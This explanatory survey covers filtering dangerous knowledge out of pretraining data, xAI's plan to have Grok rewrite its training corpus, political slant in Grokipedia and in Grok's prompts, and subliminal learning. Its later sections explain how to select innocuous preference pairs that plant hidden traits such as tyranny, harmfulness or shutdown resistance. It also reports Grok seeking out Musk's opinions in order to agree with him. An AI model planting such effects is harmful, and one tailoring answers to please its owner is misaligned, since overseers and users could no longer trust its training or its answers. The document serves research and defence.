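The two 2026 studies found opposite effects of model size. Undoing the filter took a larger share of the original training in larger protein models, but a smaller share in Rathi and Radford's larger language models. This may be partly because the larger language models trained on more data, while the protein models all trained on the same amount.

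### What developers have said about their own filters

By 2025, several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result.

Anthropic published an experiment soon afterwards. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because guessing scores 25% and only the part above that counts as knowledge:

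$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25} \approx 0.67$$

The unfiltered model scored not far above guessing, so the filter had little knowledge to remove. The researchers left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

Deep Ignorance also found that a classifier's test score is a poor guide to how well it will filter. The most accurate classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, but it cost too much to run on the whole corpus. When the researchers used it to double-check documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged, the filter stopped working, and the trained model's score on harmful questions rose slightly. They had measured accuracy on AI-written documents, which may not resemble real web pages.

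An Anthropic employee who works on misuse has since explained on X why the company did not think filtering training data was the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. The employee said that removing only the directly relevant text had fairly small effects, and that removing enough to make a model unhelpful for weapons work would probably also have removed much of its ordinary knowledge of biology and chemistry. The company preferred classifiers that screen conversations, which it can rely on because it keeps its models' weights private. The post gave no measurements, so it is hard to compare with *Deep Ignorance*.

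Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025. OpenAI reused the weapons filters it had built for GPT-4o and also cut several biology datasets by about half. The researchers found that gpt-oss scored similarly on biology to o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut, and concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins". But they attribute the difference between the two models' data to the halving, and a model can still learn most of biology from half of a large collection, so the comparison is little evidence about the effect of removing a subject altogether.

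Before the release, OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as its methods could make it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the larger model still fell short of the company's "High" threshold, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The test covered the whole model, so it doesn't show what the filter contributed.

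In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied the idea to hacking. It removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still scored higher than its predecessor. Hacking may be harder to filter out than virology because so much of it is ordinary programming.

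### Why a subject can go when a manner of speaking stays

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities. A specific fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily infer it. A propensity, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, doesn't depend on precise information, so a model can learn it from almost any training data. Other researchers had removed toxic text from pretraining and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of those studies and found that the filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

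Rathi and Radford suggest a mechanism. They trained their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with the strictest token filter refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The token-filtered model only had to detect words it had never been trained on. Toxic text lacks this signal because it consists mostly of ordinary words that the model was trained on elsewhere.

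The distinction between knowledge and propensities fits most of the OLMo results. Training on coding problems brought back a political leaning, though it could hardly have supplied a missing fact about virology. But the distinction doesn't explain why refusal, which is also a propensity, was the only habit that deletion clearly reduced. The experiments also differ in timing as well as target, since O'Brien and colleagues filtered every stage of training and Rosser and Lee filtered mainly the last. Nobody in these studies removed a phrase like "your feelings are valid" from an entire corpus and then trained a model from scratch.

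A more capable model might work out facts that were left out of its training data. A reader of O'Brien's 2025 summary objected that a model with enough general science could do this, and that the only way to prevent it would be to remove the general science too. Experiments on small models that answer single questions can't show whether the objection is right.

### What an outsider could check

*Deep Ignorance* is unusually open to checking. The team released its code, its training mix and a set of models, including the unfiltered one. Anyone can download a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart, confirm that only the unfiltered one has the dangerous knowledge, and train both further to see how long the difference lasts. The researchers withheld the dataset of filtered text as a precaution, but outsiders can run a similar filter on the published mix. They still have to trust the team's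 account of which data produced each set of weights.

An outsider can establish much less with a single model, such as gpt-oss. A low score may mean that the model is refusing to answer. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one of OpenAI's biology tests for that reason, and did well once OpenAI got around the refusals. Retraining can help distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, because hidden knowledge tends to return quickly. But it can't show whether the developer filtered out the missing knowledge or never collected much text on the subject. A good score wouldn't prove that there was no filter either, since gpt-oss had one and its biology scores were in line with those of a model with twice as much biology data.

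Outsiders can't run even the retraining test on closed models. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly filter their training data this way, "and who knows if they do it" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

The best way to show that a filter works is to compare the filtered model with an otherwise identical one trained without the filter. EleutherAI could publish its unfiltered model because the knowledge in it was a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Moonshot has a version of Kimi that scored 90.5% on its hacking test, but releasing those weights would give the public the skills the filter was meant to keep out.

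## Grok: the plan to rewrite the training corpus

In June 2025, Elon Musk said that his company xAI would use its chatbot, Grok, to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain Grok on the result. Musk proposed to correct everything, while OpenAI's filter, Anthropic's new examples and the Deep Ignorance filter each dealt with one fault or subject. xAI has published nothing showing that it carried out this plan. Grok's political answers did change over the following year, but when outsiders could find the cause, it was usually a change to the instructions or settings around the model.

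### The complaint and the plan

The dispute was about political violence. According to Fast Company (2025), Musk wrote that "the far left is murderously violent" after a gunman killed the Minnesota politician Melissa Hortman and her husband in mid-June, and Grok disputed the claim. Grok also wrote that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly". Musk called Grok's answer on the subject a "major fail" and accused it of "parroting legacy media", according to Ngo's *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (2025). But several studies support Grok's statement, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* points out.

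Musk announced the plan on X on 20 June. Grok 3.5, which he considered calling Grok 4, would rewrite the training corpus, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain on the result. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) quotes his reason: "Far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data."

He also asked X users to send in "divisive facts" for Grok's training, meaning statements that were politically incorrect but true. Many of the replies were false. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists replies claiming that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man, and Axios found replies denying the Holocaust. xAI has not said which suggestions it used, if any.

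Musk described the procedure more fully that September. Grok would take a page from Wikipedia, a book or a website and identify what was true, partly true, false or missing, then rewrite the page to remove the falsehoods, correct the half-truths and add context. telecomlive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context* describes this as a way to clean Grok's training data, while Fortune (2025) connects it to Grokipedia, the encyclopedia xAI launched the following month. The difference matters because a company can publish a rewritten encyclopedia without training a model on it.

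### What xAI has said about later models

Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025. Under Musk's plan, it would have rewritten the training corpus, so only later models could have learned from the finished version. xAI disclosed nothing about Grok 4's training datasets at launch, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

A year later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) covered the sources of pretraining data in part of one sentence: public data, data generated internally, and other data that xAI had the rights to use. A separate summary for the European market gave more detail. The July version, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), mentioned synthetic data that the company's own models made for "targeted training objectives". By August the company was calling itself SpaceXAI, and its updated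 summary added that Grok 4.3 had written some of this data and that other models had filled gaps where examples were scarce. Neither version mentioned correcting or rewriting existing text.

That omission proves little, because a corrected Wikipedia page would count as synthetic data and the form doesn't ask developers to separate rewritten pages from other model-written text. A comparison by the blogger Maynard shows that Meta and OpenAI also report using synthetic data, so xAI's answer doesn't set Grok apart. xAI may have rewritten a large part of its corpus, a small part or none.

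### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is the only large rewrite by Grok that outsiders can inspect. It opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and Musk said Grok had gone through the top million Wikipedia articles to "add, modify and delete", as PolitiFact reports. Because Wikipedia is also public, anyone can compare the rewrite with the original. To make this comparison in *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 99.8% of the articles within days of the launch.

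PolitiFact found that Grokipedia had often copied articles almost entirely from Wikipedia, and that it was less reliable where the two differed. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, also found many errors, but thought the AI was good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet. This gives some support to the "adding missing information" half of the plan.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) is the most careful test of political slant. It compares biographies of American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia, using a classifier that estimates whether the author of a sentence supports conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of Republican biographies scored as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Democratic biographies differed little between the two on average.

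This looks like party bias, but the researchers found a different pattern when they added each politician's voting record. On a scale where negative scores are liberal and positive ones conservative, a politician with score $x$ has a biography that moves to the right by about

$$0.067 + 0.227x$$

A conservative at 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, and a liberal at −0.5 moves 0.05 to the left. The change is zero at about −0.3, so moderate Democrats move slightly right while the most liberal move left, and these shifts largely cancel out. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money showed no extra shift. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. If so, a rewrite can acquire a consistent slant that nobody asked for. But the classifier can't fully separate taking a politician's side from describing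 the politician's views, so some of the pattern may come from longer descriptions of those views.

xAI has not said whether Grok trains on Grokipedia. Its crawler collects public web pages, so the articles could get in without any special plan. They also reach other companies' products: DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April*, cite a count of roughly 356,000 Grokipedia citations across AI systems, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia.

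Grokipedia's record of its changes is unreliable. DiResta and Robertson found signs of a mass rewrite on 14 March 2026. Afterwards, the public log listed many accepted corrections as rejected, although the articles still seemed to contain them. Editing stopped in late April without an announcement, but Monakhova, of the Russian news site RB.RU, reports that it has since resumed.

### What the prompts explain

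xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub in May 2025, after Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Outsiders can therefore study Grok's instructions much more closely than its training data.

According to The Decoder, the New York Times reconstructed Grok's past behaviour by asking it 41 standard political questions through xAI's API, using old prompts from different dates. As long as the model stayed the same, any systematic difference in the answers came from the prompt. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July prompt, which told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, it named the left.

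According to the Times article that FlowingData (2025) quotes, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right by 11 July, particularly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. A version for businesses, without the public prompt, gave more neutral answers.

The timing of the July changes also suggests that xAI made them through prompts, because a company can reverse a prompt within days but can't rebuild a corpus and retrain a large model on it that quickly. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that over the holiday weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Days later, Grok praised Hitler. According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, the answers swung left after xAI changed the instructions,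 then moved right again within days.

When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 also sometimes searched for what Musk had said, though nobody appears to have requested this. In a statement Willison quotes, xAI said the model identified the company as its maker and tried to agree with it. xAI again responded by changing the prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces the new line, which required answers to come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

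Published prompts don't explain every change in Grok's answers. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) recorded Grok 4's ratings of an ethnonationalist pseudo-scientific claim. On Grok's website in October 2025, the ratings ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Two weeks later they had settled between 70 and 75. Through the API, the average was 24.8 both times. The paper attributes the change to an undocumented adjustment of the website's configuration. That conclusion is reasonable, because new weights should have changed the API ratings too if the website and the API used the same model.

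| Change in Grok's answers | What outsiders know about the cause |
|---|---|
| Ignoring sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, February 2025 | A prompt instruction, which an xAI engineer confirmed |
| "White genocide" in unrelated replies, May 2025 | A prompt change, which xAI confirmed |
| Rightward movement on more than half of 41 questions, by July 2025 | Old prompts reproduce it |
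| Higher ratings for pseudo-science on the website, October 2025 | Probably configuration, since the other interface didn't change |
| Different treatment of liberals on abortion, Grok 3 to Grok 4.3 | Unknown: data, post-training and configuration are all possible |

### Comparing one version with the next

The abortion result comes from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026). Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked about abortion, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Judge models scored each position from 0 (strongly anti-abortion) to 10. When Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users, its answers averaged 9.2, so it was largely agreeing with them. Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with the same users, depending on how hard they pressed, and still gave conservative answers to conservative users.

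Most of this would not have shown up in a simple average, because both versions often refused to take a position. With refusals counted as a neutral 5, they averaged 5.10 and 4.72. The study also depended on testing Grok 3 before xAI withdrew it.

Grok 3 came out before Musk announced the plan and Grok 4.3 well after it, so a rewritten corpus might have caused this change, but so might new preference data. A Business Insider investigation, cited by CBS News, found that xAI told its "AI tutors", who help train Grok, to look for "woke ideology". Graham and colleagues moved GPT-4.1's politics with only 200 fine-tuning examples, so a developer would not need to rewrite the training corpus to get this result. Timoneda doesn't claim to know the cause.

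Comparisons with other companies' models also give mixed results. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven models leaned left and Grok was slightly right of centre, but its answers varied so much that the lean was not statistically significant. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which used 107 proposals from the Swedish election, found that Grok was the least like the other five models. For example, it opposed a third legal gender, while the others supported one on average. But *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that Grok 4.3 was very similar to a small GPT model on the war in Ukraine, with both leaning clearly towards Ukraine. These studies don't show why Grok differs from its rivals where it does.

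### The case for rewriting

Musk's premise is sound, because the web contains mistakes, outdated claims and fabrications, and a model trained to predict them will learn some of them. A developer who leaves the text unaltered still shapes the corpus by choosing which sites to crawl, what to filter and what to repeat. Even Wikipedia may have a slant. Fortune mentions a 2024 report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, which found suggestive evidence that Wikipedia used more positive language about prominent left-leaning politicians.

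Retraining could also change tendencies that prompts don't. The prompts moved most of Grok's answers to the right, but others moved to the left. The liberal lean of Rosser and Lee's OLMo model probably arose before fine-tuning, so a developer would have to change the earlier training data to remove it at the source.

Using a model to rewrite a corpus is ordinary engineering. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an experiment with text from Wikipedia. A model trained ten times on the original text correctly answered 23.8% of the short factual questions on a test, while one trained once on each of ten rewritten versions correctly answered 28.9%. The scale of Musk's plan is also plausible, given how much synthetic data went into *K2-Horizon*.

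Moonshot, however, was trying to preserve the meaning. Its pipeline checked each rewritten passage against the original and treated added or missing facts as faults. The purpose of Musk's rewrite is to make such changes, so xAI would need another way to tell a correction from a mistake, and it has not described one.

### Who decides what is an error

The plan began with an answer from Grok that Musk called wrong but several studies supported. If an editor deleted such claims as errors, the new corpus would contain less evidence against Musk's view, and when a model trained on it produced that view, the view would seem to follow from the data. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk dismissed from Twitter in 2022, told Axios that other companies were having the same conversations and that Musk had said "the quiet part out loud". She suggested treating powerful models somewhat like public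 utilities instead of relying on a few companies to be good.

One reply is that competition limits how far a company can go. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, summarises an argument by a commentator named Williams that AI companies serve users of every political persuasion, who will leave if the answers are unreliable. Williams considers Grokipedia fairly reliable, at least compared with Musk's own posts. His argument is much stronger for claims that users can check, such as the date of an election, than for the choice of facts in a biography, because users rarely notice what is missing.

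Another difficulty is that Grok learned from the same web it is supposed to correct. If a false claim is common enough that Grok learned it as true, Grok may well leave it in place or add it to pages that were correct. Fortune reported that Musk raised a similar concern in January 2025, when he compared training on synthetic data to a model writing an essay and then grading it. Grokipedia later came close to working that way. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) found that Grok both proposed and approved most of the changes.

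But a model can sometimes improve on its own work. It can search for better sources, check arithmetic, and find contradictions between pages. Claude Sonnet 4's revisions of its own training examples worked, but it had Anthropic's constitution as a written standard. A similar approach could work for chemistry or dates. In political disputes, people disagree about the standard itself, so a second review by the same model may only repeat its first judgment.

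### When a correction is also a slant

An example from Koch and Posztos shows why readers would struggle to judge the result. In 2019 Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law banning most abortions after a heartbeat is detectable. Wikipedia describes this in a plain sentence, while Grokipedia's version opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's.

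The added phrase is accurate, relevant background, and an editor told to supply missing context could defend it. A fact-checker would pass both sentences. The slant comes from which background the editor adds and to whose biography, so someone can see it only by comparing many articles with their originals.

Outsiders can't make that comparison with a private training corpus, because they can see the model's changed answers but not the original or rewritten pages. xAI could answer the objection by publishing a large random sample of pages before and after correction, along with the instructions it gave Grok. It already publishes prompts, but it has gone to court against a California law that requires developers to describe their training data.

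### Two official attempts to shape political output

China regulates the data directly. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect in November 2025. Under a draft of the standard, a developer must assess each source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". The earlier technical document lists 31 risks to check for, from discrimination to inciting the overthrow of the socialist system. It requires people to inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole corpus, and at least 96% of them must be free of all 31 risks. Automated checks must cover at least 10% of the corpus, with a pass rate of 98%. The same document also sets tests for the model's answers. The rules have the developer and the regulator carry out assessments,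 but don't provide for public disclosure of the corpus. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies are competing so fiercely. The thresholds also limit only forbidden material, so a corpus could pass even if it presented only one side of every permitted argument.

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires U.S. agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral and truthful when users ask for facts. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma to avoid. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. These are standards for outputs, but vendors can meet part of them through disclosure, such as by sharing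 a system prompt. In December 2025, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget directed agencies to write the two principles, truthfulness and neutrality, into contracts and to obtain at least an acceptable-use policy, a model or data card, user guidance, and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including information about training, but the guidance discourages them from demanding sensitive technical details such as model weights. It doesn't limit what goes into a training corpus or require vendors to show one. A company that had rewritten its training data could give an agency its system prompt and a short model card, and the agency would learn about the rewrite only if it asked how the data had been changed.

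## Selecting ordinary examples to produce a hidden effect

Outsiders found the slant in Grokipedia by comparing its articles with the originals, because Grok had changed the text. A developer can also steer a model without changing any text, by choosing which examples from an ordinary dataset to train on. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) introduced a method for this, called logit-linear selection, in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. They used it to make models reply in a language that appeared nowhere in the chosen examples, bring up a particular animal, or answer like a tyrant. Someone reading the examples one by one may not notice any of these effects. Other researchers have since recovered readable descriptions of some hidden effects, but they need the dataset to do it.

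### Scoring a preference pair

The method starts from preference data. Let $p$ be the prompt, $r^+$ the preferred response and $r^-$ the rejected one. Whoever does the selecting describes the behaviour they want in a system prompt, $s$, such as an instruction to love owls. They then take a model, the selector, and measure how probable it finds each response with and without the system prompt. The selector doesn't write anything. The score of a pair is

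$$w = \left[\log P(r^+ \mid p,s) - \log P(r^- \mid p,s)\right] - \left[\log P(r^+ \mid p) - \log P(r^- \mid p)\right]$$

The first bracket is the gap between the two responses with the system prompt, and the second is the gap without it. A positive score means the system prompt widens the gap in favour of the preferred response.

The table gives invented log-probabilities for two hypothetical pairs, one about storing bread and the other about mending a bicycle. Neither pair mentions owls.

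| | Bread | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, no system prompt | −40.0 | −55.0 |
| Rejected response, no system prompt | −42.0 | −58.0 |
| Gap without the prompt | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Preferred response, owl prompt | −41.0 | −57.0 |
| Rejected response, owl prompt | −44.3 | −59.4 |
| Gap with the prompt | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Score | +1.3 | −0.6 |

The owl prompt makes all four responses less likely, as expected, since none of them is about owls. But in the bread pair it lowers the likelihood of the rejected response more than that of the preferred one, so the preferred response goes from about 7 times as likely as the rejected one to about 27 times as likely. The method can therefore keep the bread pair, and it drops the bicycle pair, even though the selector gave the preferred response a larger advantage in the bicycle pair without the owl prompt. The shift in the bread pair might come from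 a slight difference in tone or vocabulary that no reader would connect with owls.

Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of seminar slides, explains that in practice the method also divides each score by the length of the response, discards negative scores and keeps a fraction of the highest. Aden-Ali and colleagues used Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset for training helpful assistants. Their selector was OLMo 2 7B, and they kept the top tenth, according to lecture slides by one of them (Shetty, 2026, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*). They removed examples directly related to the target behaviour, then trained a student model on the rest, with no system prompt.

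### Why small leanings add up

The explanation rests on an assumption about how language models behave. Imagine a table with a row for every possible system prompt and a column for every possible combination of prompt and response. Each cell holds the log-probability that the model gives to that response. The table is astronomically large, but the assumption is that it has a simple structure: one list of roughly 10,000 numbers for each row and another for each column are enough to reconstruct every cell approximately. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank. In symbols,

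$$\log P(r \mid p,s) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p,r) \rangle$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is the list for the system prompt, $\psi(p,r)$ is the list for the prompt and response, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Putting this into the score gives

$$w \approx \langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing),\; \psi(p,r^+) - \psi(p,r^-) \rangle$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty system prompt. The first difference is the direction in which the owl prompt moves the model. The second is, roughly, the direction in which training on this pair pushes it. A high score means that the two directions partly agree.

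The agreement is tiny for any one pair. Suppose each chosen pair pushes the model 0.02 units towards owls and 1 unit in an unrelated direction (these figures are also invented). Over 25,000 pairs, the pushes towards owls add up to 500 units. If the unrelated pushes point in random directions, they mostly cancel, leaving about $\sqrt{25{,}000}$, or 158 units. In a random sample of pairs, the pushes towards and away from owls would largely cancel too, so the model would not develop a preference for owls.

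Syla and Li (2026) state two further assumptions in lecture notes that share the paper's title, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. The first is that fine-tuning mostly changes $\phi(\varnothing)$, the model's default state, and hardly changes $\psi$. The second is that different models have similar versions of $\psi$, which would explain why pairs chosen with one model can also affect another.

There is some evidence for the low-rank structure itself. Shetty describes earlier measurements on a range of modern models, in which the approximation improved steadily as the lists got longer. The structure was absent in untrained networks and appeared early in pretraining. Aden-Ali and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a student trained on the chosen pairs shifts its preferences in a direction correlated with the effect of the system prompt. But these assumptions hold only approximately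 for real models, and whether low rank explains the effect remained an open question at the Stanford seminar.

If the explanation is right, Rosser and Lee's results are less surprising. They suspected that each example in OLMo's data contributed only a little to habits such as arguing both sides, and deleting the top tenth of such examples would leave thousands of others that each have a small effect.

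### A language, an animal and a tyrant

For the animal tests, Aden-Ali and colleagues removed every example that mentioned the target animal. They then asked the student ten general-knowledge questions, 100 times each, and counted how often its answers mentioned the animal. In Shetty's sample answer, a model trained to favour elephants gives budgeting advice and warns of large unexpected bills, which it calls "the elephant in the bushes". ChatGPT also used goblins as metaphors in unrelated answers. OpenAI could search its training data for the word "goblin", but a search for "elephant" in this student's data would find nothing.

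For the language tests, the researchers used a system prompt to instruct the selector to answer everything in a language such as Spanish, and they restricted the data to English. The student started replying in Spanish without being asked. It must have learned Spanish in pretraining, so the chosen pairs only had to get it to use the language.

The third target was an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity. When told that it ruled a kingdom and asked how it would handle challenges to its authority, the student recommended punishing dissent harshly and rewriting public narratives. This result is harder to interpret because no rule can reliably filter out harshness, as a simple one can for Spanish sentences or mentions of elephants. The preferred answers may still be slightly harsher than the rejected ones, and a patient reader might notice the difference.

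*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that a chosen subset keeps its effect across models with different architectures. The results on the Stanford slides show this for the animal and tyrant tests, but in the language test the same model selected the data and was trained on it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) reproduced the transfer with other behaviours in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They used a small OLMo 2 model to choose 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu pairs for sycophancy, and another 25,000 for a wish to harm people. Five student models, including some from the Llama and Qwen families, showed the intended trait more strongly after training on the chosen pairs than after training on random pairs.

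The method works less well on supervised fine-tuning data. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that such data is less varied, and that its examples already jointly push the model in some other direction. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested the fine-tuning version on eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown and condoning drunk driving, in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. It worked for four of them.

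The strength of the hidden effect also depends on the training settings. Training on chosen pairs usually uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. A higher value of one setting, $\beta$, keeps the student closer to the original model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) selected pairs from four other preference datasets to instil a love of owls. With pairs from one of these datasets, SHP, the student barely acquired the preference at a $\beta$ of 0.02, and raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it. Most people would expect the hidden effect to weaken when the student has to stay closer to the original model.

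Someone who wanted to plant an effect would need a large pool of pairs to choose from and a reason to publish or supply the subset. Both are plausible, since developers often release filtered versions of public datasets. Every example in such a release would match the original word for word. Anyone could compute the same scores for the subset and the full dataset and check whether the subset's average was unusually high, but they would first have to guess which behaviour to test for. Shetty also raises a defensive use, in which a dataset's owner plants a harmless effect as a watermark.

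### Learning from a biased model's numbers

Logit-linear selection generalises a finding about data that models write. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only plain lists of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy picked owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original did, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

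Syla and Li explain this with the same idea of small leanings. When a teacher writes with the system prompt $s$, its responses are on average more likely with that prompt than without it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(\cdot \mid p,s)}\left[\log P(r \mid p,s) - \log P(r \mid p)\right] \ge 0$$

This average can't be negative, whatever the teacher writes about. Thousands of number lists together lean towards owls, though any single list may lean away from them.

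However, number lists rarely affect a different model. In tests Anthropic published, they did not reliably transfer traits between models with different starting weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. If all models shared the same $\psi$, number lists should transfer traits between model families as selected pairs do, so the low-rank explanation seems incomplete here.

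The link between an animal and certain numbers seems to be largely an accident of one model's weights, which a model with other weights would not share. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) give evidence for this in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. If the link depended on meaning, a model that loves cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives, and adding random noise to its weights should blur that connection and weaken the effect. When they added the same noise to teacher and student, the effect instead grew by a factor of 1.9 in a small Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model.

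### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary prose, which is more typical training data than random numbers, and fixed the meaning of each sentence in advance. They started with 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, on subjects such as microscopes, and told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and paraphrase the sentences. They used a model to score how faithful each paraphrase was, kept only the most faithful, and removed any that contained words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

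| Teacher's favourite | Rise in the student's preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The comparison student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no favourite animal, so paraphrasing alone can't explain the difference.

In a second test, the teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted the animal it was supposed to love, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. Training on these paraphrases still raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points and for eagles by 12.8. A second judge found that the teacher had softened or reversed the insult in fewer than 0.5% of the accepted paraphrases, so a filter that removes every kind word about dolphins would have been useless. However, nobody checked by hand whether the paraphrases were faithful in general, and the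 study covered only one small model and only animal preferences.

Feng and colleagues review a less hidden version called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers everyday questions and a judge removes any answer that hints at the teacher's preference. Training on the remaining answers affects even models from other families. Later investigations found that these answers contain subtle traces of the preference, which people and models can often identify by reading. Pairs chosen by logit-linear selection also work across families, so they may also contain hints that a reader could learn to see.

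### A fragile effect

Whether subliminal learning happens depends heavily on how the developer trains the student. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 lists of numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they updated all its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

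Earlier researchers had found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and concluded that it was a by-product of using adapters. Feng and colleagues reproduced that pattern but found that it came from using one learning rate for every adapter size. When they tuned the rate separately for each size, the smallest adapters did best. With 500,000 lists, updating all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating the same 10,000 lists 40 times worked much less well than using new ones.

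They suggest that loving cats is a simple change to the model, and that whatever favours simple solutions, such as a small adapter or a lot of varied data, makes the student more likely to learn it. But developers often use small adapters and penalties to limit side effects, and such penalties help contain emergent misalignment.

The role of adapter size is less clear with selected preference pairs. Feng and colleagues found that small adapters passed on the effect better than full training did, though the trend among adapters of different sizes was weaker. But in the LessWrong post *subliminal learning happens at every rank*, the effect grew with adapter size.

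A dataset can carry a hidden preference even if a model trained on it doesn't show one. Hu and colleagues trained two Llama models on number lists in the standard way, and the animals the models named as favourites barely changed. When they added 16 random tokens to the models' system prompt during both training and testing, the preference appeared. It also appeared when they trained only the embeddings, the vectors that represent a model's input tokens. So a developer may find nothing wrong in a small trial on a new dataset and still get a different result in the real training run.

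Behavioural tests can also miss what the student has learned. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* describes a student, Phi-3-medium, that acquired an internal representation of its teacher's bias towards certain answer letters but did not choose those letters more often.

### What people notice when they read the data

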